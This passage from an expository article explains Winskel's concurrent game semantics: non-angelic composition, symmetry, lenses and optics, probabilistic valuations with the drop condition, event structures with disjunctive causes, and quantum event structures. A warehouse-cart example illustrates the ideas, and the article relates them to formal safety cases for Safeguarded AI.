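Computer scientists call such a semantics "angelic" because it omits the branches that get stuck or run forever. It suits *may* testing, which checks whether some run succeeds, but a safety argument more often needs *must* testing, which checks whether every run succeeds. Winskel therefore records "stopping configurations", the points at which the system can come to rest before hiding is applied, and uses these in place of the configurations with no further Player move.

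*Non-angelic Concurrent Game Semantics*, by Castellan, Clairambault and colleagues, changes composition itself. Its first version of composition hides no internal steps. Copycat is then an identity only up to weak bisimulation, a looser equivalence that matches visible moves and allows any number of internal steps between them. The strategies also grow quickly, and weak bisimulation takes a lot of computation to check and can equate a program that must finish with one that might not.

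They therefore kept each internal event that is in direct conflict with another event at some configuration, and hid the rest. The system makes its choices at the events that were kept. In the cart example, the choice between "ready" and "fault" stays in the model, and so does the branch without a stop. Copycat is again an identity up to renaming of events. To test the approach, Castellan and colleagues interpreted a small programming language with random-looking choices and showed that the model correctly predicts whether a program may finish, whether it must finish, and whether it can always still finish. This seems a convincing reply, although the strategies must also make their choices by internal events before acting on them.

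### Repeated moves and symmetry

A sensor that can fire many times needs a separate event for each firing (l₁, l₂, l₃ and so on). Often it doesn't matter which of these copies a controller uses. But without further structure, a strategy that responds to the third copy counts as different from one that responds to the seventh, and constructions that should agree give different results.

Castellan (2014), with Pierre Clairambault and Winskel, added symmetry to the games. A symmetry is a collection of one-to-one matchings between configurations that count as essentially the same. If two configurations match and one of them grows, the other must be able to grow in a matching way. Castellan, Clairambault and Winskel found conditions under which copycat is still an identity, up to a suitable equivalence of strategies. These conditions were sufficient but not necessary, so some pre-strategies that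 compose correctly could fail them.

Paquet and Winskel closed this gap in *Concurrent Strategies as Street Fibrations* (2026). They proved that, under a weaker notion of equivalence, copycat is an identity for exactly those pre-strategies that give a "Street fibration", a looser version of the discrete fibration above. When y ⊑ σx, there must still be a corresponding x′, but σx′ need only be symmetric to y, and x′ need only be unique up to symmetry. They also gave exact conditions for the stronger equivalence of 2014, though describing that case purely in terms of fibrations is still an open problem. The new framework includes "thin" games, a rival approach.

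Paquet and Winskel expect the result to help with formalising concurrent games in a proof assistant, software that checks proofs mechanically. Anyone who wanted machine-checked certificates about strategies would need such a formalisation.

### Lenses, optics, open games and learners

Other researchers describe agents using functions with extra inputs and outputs. In *Making Concurrency Functional*, Winskel (2022) derives several of these descriptions from concurrent games by restricting which moves the games contain and who can see them.

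In the simplest case, every move of A and B is a Player move. A strategy from A to B then receives moves in A and produces moves in B. If it is deterministic (consistent Opponent moves always lead to consistent Player moves), it amounts to a function from configurations of A to configurations of B. This function is stable, meaning roughly that each piece of output depends on a definite finite part of the input.

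A *lens* adds a reply. Suppose the cart sends a warehouse supervisor a status report, and the supervisor sends back an order. Two functions describe the cart's side:

- f(x) is the report that the cart sends in state x;
- g(x, y) is the instruction to the motors in state x after the order y.

Winskel obtains lenses from games A = A₁ ∥ A₂, where A₁ has only Player moves, at access level 1, and A₂ has only Opponent moves, at level 2. A deterministic strategy from A to B has inputs x from A₁ and y from B₂, and outputs in B₁ and A₂. The access levels prevent a move in B₁ from depending on one in B₂, so the report f(x) cannot depend on the order y. The strategy is therefore exactly a pair of functions f and g, which give the report f(x) in B₁ and the instruction g(x, y) in A₂. If the supervisor in turn reports to a head office by a lens f′, g′, composing the strategies gives the usual rule for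 composing lenses. The report is then f′(f(x)) and the instruction is g(x, g′(f(x), y)), where y is now the head office's order.

If the strategy can make nondeterministic choices, two separate functions are not enough, because the instruction may depend on a choice made while preparing the report. An *optic* handles this with a store Q. Its outward part turns A₁ into B₁ and Q, and its return part turns Q and B₂ into A₂. Winskel proves that general strategies between these games are equivalent to optics, just as deterministic ones are equivalent to lenses. When the available replies may depend on the report, the same method gives dependent lenses and a form of dependent optic that appears to be new.

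The connection to open games and learners is less developed. An *open game* is a component of an economic game, with connections for observations, choices and payoffs. A *learner* is a function with adjustable parameters and rules for updating them and passing an error signal back, as in the training of a neural network. Earlier work presented both as lenses or optics with parameters. Winskel obtains a form of open game as a strategy from A ∥ P to B, where each configuration of P specifies how the participants play, and suggests adding payoffs to bring in Nash equilibria. His treatment is one paragraph long, with no theorem and no separate construction for learners.

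These results would let someone who has modelled an agent as a lens reuse that model in a concurrent game. The game can also describe exchanges whose pattern changes as they go on, which a lens cannot do because it allows only a single report and reply. Neural networks need further work because their training relies on differentiable functions of real numbers, while the equivalences Winskel proves are for stable functions and their nondeterministic counterparts. Winskel outlines a way to attach smooth functions to strategies, but leaves most of that case to future work.

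## How are probability and quantum effects added?

The strategies so far describe what a controller may do, but not how likely it is to do it. Safeguarded AI needs these probabilities because its specifications limit the probability of harm. A probabilistic model of the cart must handle several kinds of uncertainty. The controller may act at random or fail at a known rate, and its designer can assign probabilities to this behavior. A person may or may not walk in front of a sensor, and the designer often has no basis for assigning a probability to that. If the detection and the cart's entry are concurrent, the model also doesn't specify which came first.

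Winskel's theory assigns probabilities to Player's moves but leaves the probabilities of Opponent's choices unspecified until someone supplies a model of the environment. It assigns no probability to the order of concurrent events.

### Configuration valuations

Winskel worked out the basic definition under the ECSYM grant. A configuration valuation is a function v that gives each finite configuration of a strategy a number from 0 to 1. Winskel, in *On Probabilistic Distributed Strategies*, interprets v(x) as the probability that play reaches x, and perhaps goes further, given that Opponent makes the moves in x. The values of all the configurations don't add up to 1, because a play that reaches {g, d} has also reached {g}. The function must meet three conditions:

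- v(∅) = 1.
- If y extends x by Opponent moves alone, then v(y) = v(x).
- If x₁, …, xₙ each extend y by Player moves alone, then

v(y) − Σ (−1)^(|I|+1) v(⋃ᵢ∈I xᵢ) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the non-empty sets I ⊆ {1, …, n} for which the union is a configuration.

The last of these is the drop condition. Its left-hand side is the probability that play reaches y but none of x₁, …, xₙ, so it cannot be negative. For n = 1 it means that v never rises as Player makes moves. For n = 2 it becomes

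v(y) − v(x₁) − v(x₂) + v(x₁ ∪ x₂) ≥ 0.

The final term adds back the plays that reach both x₁ and x₂, because they were subtracted twice. If x₁ and x₂ conflict, no play reaches both and the term disappears.

Winskel proves that checking extensions by a single event is enough. He also proves that without Opponent moves, the values on finite configurations determine exactly one probability measure on all configurations, including infinite ones. A modeller can therefore work with finite histories and still get a definite probability for an outcome such as "the cart never stops".

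Under the condition on Opponent moves, causal independence between the two sides implies probabilistic independence. If g and l are concurrent, then v({g, l}) = v({g}), so a detection cannot change the chance that the cart enters. For that chance to depend on a sensor reading, the designer has to make the entry causally depend on the reading. The implication from causal to probabilistic independence is a form of what *Strategies with Parallel Causes* (de Visme and Winskel, 2016) calls the Limited Markov Condition.

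Two concurrent Player moves may still be correlated, so concurrency does not guarantee probabilistic independence. Suppose a and b are concurrent Player moves with v({a}) = v({b}) = 1/2, and let v({a, b}) = p. Since v cannot increase as a configuration grows, p is at most 1/2. The drop condition at ∅ gives 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + p ≥ 0, so p is at least 0. Any p from 0 to 1/2 is allowed. The moves are independent if p = 1/4, always occur together if p = 1/2, and never occur together if p = 0, even though the event structure has no conflict between them.

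The theory has to allow such correlations because composition hides internal moves. Hiding an event that influences both a and b can leave them concurrent but correlated.

Suppose a world model treats the failures of two power lines as chance events with no dependency between them, and each line fails with probability 0.01. The probability that both fail could be anything from 0 to 0.01. If the failures are independent, it is 0.0001, a hundredth of the maximum. Anyone auditing the model therefore has to check this joint probability as well as the absence of a dependency.

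### The cart with numbers

Suppose a faulty controller enters the crossing with probability 0.1, whether or not anyone is there. If the left sensor detects a person, the controller stops the cart unless it enters. Leaving out r and d for simplicity, we get

v({g}) = v({g, l}) = 0.1 and v({l, s}) = 0.9.

The configuration {l} has value 1, since l is an Opponent move. The drop there is 1 − 0.1 − 0.9 = 0, so the drop condition holds and the cart is certain either to stop or to enter after a detection.

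These numbers give no probability for a detection. To get one, we need a counter-strategy, which is a strategy for the environment with its own valuation. If l has probability 0.5 whatever the cart does, we multiply the two valuations. The configuration {l, s} gets 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and {l, g} gets 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Differences between the products give the probability of each final outcome:

| Outcome | Probability |
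|---|---|
| Detection, cart stops | 0.45 |
| Detection, cart enters | 0.05 |
| No detection, cart enters | 0.05 |
| No detection, cart waits | 0.45 |

The valuation assigns 0.05 to a detection together with an entry, without separating cases where the detection comes first from cases where the entry does. A specification that forbids only detection before entry therefore needs a more detailed model.

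The controller's valuation also bounds the probability of {l, g} when nobody knows how likely a detection is. The environment's values never exceed 1, so this probability is at most 0.1 in any environment. It equals 0.1 if a person always steps in front of the sensor once the cart has entered. This is the kind of bound Dalrymple wanted, and it doesn't require a probability for human behaviour.

More generally, a modeller can attach a payoff to each outcome and look for the strategy that guarantees the highest average payoff. Winskel conjectured that race-free games with bounded concurrency and a measurable payoff have a value, meaning that the highest average Player can guarantee equals the lowest average to which Opponent can limit Player. He had not proved this when he summarised the ECSYM work in 2016.

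### Composition and hidden failures

When two components are connected, each configuration of the composite before hiding gets the product of the values from the two sides. After hiding, a configuration takes the value of the smallest configuration from before hiding that contains it.

Probabilities can reveal failures that hiding erases. Suppose the sensor unit answers l with either "ready", with probability 0.9, or "fault", with probability 0.1, and the brake unit stops the cart only after "ready". Without probabilities, the composite looks like a controller that always stops the cart. With them, v({l}) = 1 and v({l, s}) = 0.9, and the difference of 0.1 is the probability that the cart stays at {l}. Winskel gives a similar example in which the composite makes its only move with probability 1/6 and does nothing with probability 5/6. The failure shows up only if someone has assigned the fault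 a probability, so stopping configurations are still useful when that probability is unknown.

### Why games must be race-free

Suppose a forklift needs the same crossing, and only one vehicle can enter. Let h be the forklift's entry, an Opponent move in conflict with g. If the cart's strategy plays g with probability 1 and the forklift's plays h with probability 1, each valuation is acceptable on its own. But their product gives 1 to both {g} and {h}, so the drop at ∅ is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

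The two probabilities don't determine who moves first. Winskel expects a model of such races to need stochastic rates, which describe how quickly each event tends to occur. He thinks these rates would not be hard to add if internal events stayed visible, but composition normally hides those events. He therefore restricts probabilistic strategies to race-free games, which rule out such conflicts. This also makes copycat deterministic, so it can have value 1 everywhere and still act as an identity for composition.

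The restriction affects how engineers write the model, since vehicles, programs and people often compete for the same thing. One solution is to add an arbiter. The cart requests entry, and the environment replies "go" or "wait". These two replies conflict, but both are Opponent moves, so there is no race. The forklift's entry can then conflict with "go" instead of directly with g. The proof applies to the real warehouse only if the warehouse also has the arbiter.

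### Two sensors and one stop

Winskel found a more surprising limit of the theory only after adding probability. Suppose the cart must stop if either sensor detects a person, and must not stop otherwise. As before, the strategy needs two conflicting copies of the stop, s₁ after l and s₂ after r.

If each sensor is perfectly reliable, then v({l, s₁}) = 1 and v({r, s₂}) = 1. Now suppose both sensors detect someone. Opponent moves do not change v, so

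v({l, r}) = v({l, r, s₁}) = v({l, r, s₂}) = 1.

No configuration contains both s₁ and s₂, so the drop at {l, r} is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Therefore, no valuation can make both sensors reliable. If s₁ has probability p₁ after l and s₂ has probability p₂ after r, the drop condition requires p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1. Adding more copies of the stop doesn't help, because all of them would conflict and their probabilities could still sum to at most 1.

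The best choice that treats the sensors equally is to give each a probability of 1/2. The cart then always stops if both sensors fire, but only half the time if just one does. Winskel reports that this strategy is optimal among those that ordinary event structures can express, even though wiring both sensors to the brake would easily solve the problem physically.

Without probability, the two conflicting copies work well enough, which helps explain why the problem went unnoticed. De Visme and Winskel add that models based on orderings of events leave out causes, while graphical models in statistics allow several causes but generally don't hide variables. The problem appears when a model combines causality, probability and hiding. A safety case for a system built from parts probably needs all three.

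It also affects recursive definitions, which need a strategy for duplicating a game. In the probabilistic version of this strategy, for a game with a single Opponent move, Player has to choose which of two copies of the move to respond to. If Opponent makes only one of them, Player doesn't react half the time, and some of the usual laws of recursion fail.

### Event structures with disjunctive causes

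An older generalisation, called general event structures, lets an event have several alternative sets of causes. It could list {l} and {r} as alternative causes of a single event s. But then the condition on Opponent moves gives

v({l, s}) = v({l, r, s}) = v({r, s}),

so both sensors would need the same reliability.

General event structures also fail when we hide events. In a counterexample by de Visme and Winskel, e can occur after b and c together, or after d alone, and a conflicts with b. If a and e have both occurred, d must have caused e. After hiding b, {a, c} and {c, e} are both configurations contained in the configuration {a, c, d, e}. In a general event structure, their union {a, c, e} would have to be a configuration, but it isn't, because it lacks d.

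De Visme and Winskel's repair is to treat each way of causing an event as an object in its own right. An event structure with disjunctive causes is an ordinary event structure (P, ≤, Con) with an equivalence relation ≡ that groups together the causes of the same event. The one extra condition is that no causal history contains two different but equivalent members:

if p₁ ≤ p, p₂ ≤ p and p₁ ≡ p₂, then p₁ = p₂.

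For the cart, s₁ ≡ s₂ and the two no longer conflict, so both can appear in one configuration, where they count as a single stop. With perfect sensors, all the values can be 1, and the drop at {l, r} becomes 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0.

The sensors can now also have different reliabilities. Suppose s₁ has probability 0.9 after l, and s₂ has probability 0.8 after r. If the sensors work independently and both detect someone, both respond with probability 0.72, and the cart stops with probability 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.72 = 0.98. The drop condition allows any joint probability from 0.7 to 0.8, so the probability of stopping can be anywhere from 0.9 to 1. If dirt tends to block both sensors at once, the lower end of that range is more realistic.

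The repair supports hiding and composition, and ordinary event structures are the special case in which ≡ relates each event only to itself. It seems convincing, although modelling tools would have to track which events count as the same. Winskel sketched it in the 2015 paper on probabilistic strategies, where he acknowledged ECSYM's support.

### Continuous distributions and continuous time

A configuration valuation can describe some continuous distributions. Winskel's example is an infinite stream of binary digits, with one event for each possible finite sequence. If the valuation assigns 1/2ⁿ to each sequence of n digits, every infinite stream has probability 0, but the set of all infinite streams has probability 1. We can read the digits as a number between 0 and 1 and so describe a uniformly distributed voltage to any precision.

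A single reading that can take any real value is harder to model. If each number from 0 to 1 is a separate event, all these events conflict, and the distribution is uniform, then each event has probability zero. The values on finite configurations are then 1 for ∅ and 0 for everything else, the same as if no reading ever occurred. Winskel notes that his definition does not cover a uniform distribution on these events.

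Hugo Paquet and Winskel later addressed continuous distributions in "Continuous Probability Distributions in Concurrent Games" (2018). Such distributions are useful for a world model because sensor errors, delays and electricity demand are usually continuous.

A continuous distribution can describe how uncertain a voltage is at one reading, but a model of the grid in continuous time also has to relate the voltage at each moment to its value just before. Making every instant an event would still break the finite-causes axiom. A modeller could instead use one event per clock tick and let the distribution of each reading depend on the previous reading. This approximates a differential equation, and someone would have to show separately that nothing dangerous can happen between ticks.

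Time could be a random value attached to an event, such as the delay before the brakes engage. This would not resolve a race, because the delays would have to determine which event happens to do so. Winskel mentions a separate extension of the games, based on a structure from category theory called a factorisation system, in which strategies may be continuous processes. He presents it as a consequence of the general theory and does not apply it to physical dynamics.

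### Quantum event structures

In quantum mechanics, the order of two tests can change the probability of their results. Event structures suit this because they already record which events have a fixed order. Winskel's quantum event structures, also from the ECSYM period, assign each event e an operator Qₑ on a Hilbert space, the vector space of the system's possible states. A unitary operator represents a preparation, such as letting the system evolve undisturbed, and a projection represents passing a yes-or-no test.

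Concurrent events must have operators that commute, so if e and e′ are concurrent, QₑQₑ′ = Qₑ′Qₑ. Each finite configuration x then has a single operator Aₓ, which we get by composing the operators of its events in any order that respects their dependencies. If the initial state is a density operator ρ (a matrix that can describe both a quantum state and uncertainty about it), the configuration has the value

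v(x) = Tr(Aₓ†Aₓρ),

where † is the conjugate transpose and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. For a definite state ψ, this is the squared length of the vector Aₓψ.

Suppose a qubit, the quantum version of a bit, starts in state |0⟩. Event a is the qubit passing a test for |0⟩, and event b is the qubit passing a test for |+⟩, the equal superposition of |0⟩ and |1⟩. The probability that a and then b occur is 1/2, but the probability that b and then a occur is 1/4. The events cannot be concurrent, because {a, b} would not have a single probability.

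If a and b conflict, with v({a}) = 1 and v({b}) = 1/2, the drop at ∅ is 1 − 1 − 1/2 = −1/2. The drop is negative, so the values don't form a single probability distribution over the whole event structure. This is expected because they come from two different experiments, and only one of those can be the first test on a given qubit.

Winskel proves that the values do form a valuation within any single configuration w, and so determine a unique probability distribution on the configurations contained in w. He treats w as an experiment whose events are the preparations and tests to carry out. The smaller configurations are the points where the experiment may end. Physicists who use the "consistent histories" approach normally impose extra conditions to decide which histories can share a probability distribution, but Winskel only requires the histories to fit inside one configuration.

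Winskel also extends the result to structures with conflicts, provided that the operators of immediately conflicting events compose to zero, as they do for the outcomes 0 and 1 of a measurement on a qubit. All the outcomes of such a measurement can then share one distribution.

### Quantum strategies and quantum Petri nets

In Winskel's first definition, a quantum game is a game whose moves carry operators in this way, and a quantum strategy is a probabilistic strategy in such a game. Player and Opponent together choose which experiment to run on a quantum system. Player's valuation gives the chance of choosing particular preparations and tests, while the operators and the initial state give the chance that the tests succeed.

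Pierre Clairambault, de Visme and Winskel developed quantum strategies further in two 2019 papers, *Concurrent Quantum Strategies* and *Game semantics for quantum programming*. *Non-deterministic, probabilistic, and quantum effects through the lens of event structures* (2024) refines Winskel's quantum event structures to match the probabilistic ones more closely. In *Quantum Petri Nets with Event Structure semantics* (2025), Joachim, de Visme, Haar and Winskel connect quantum Petri nets to event structures, as Nielsen and colleagues did for ordinary nets in 1981.

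No published work appears to apply the quantum part to AI safety. Winskel's summary of the ECSYM results discusses quantum experiments and the interpretation of quantum theory but does not mention AI safety. A world model for a warehouse cart, a power grid or an Android device could omit the quantum operators. They would become relevant if an AI system controlled a quantum computer or a quantum network.
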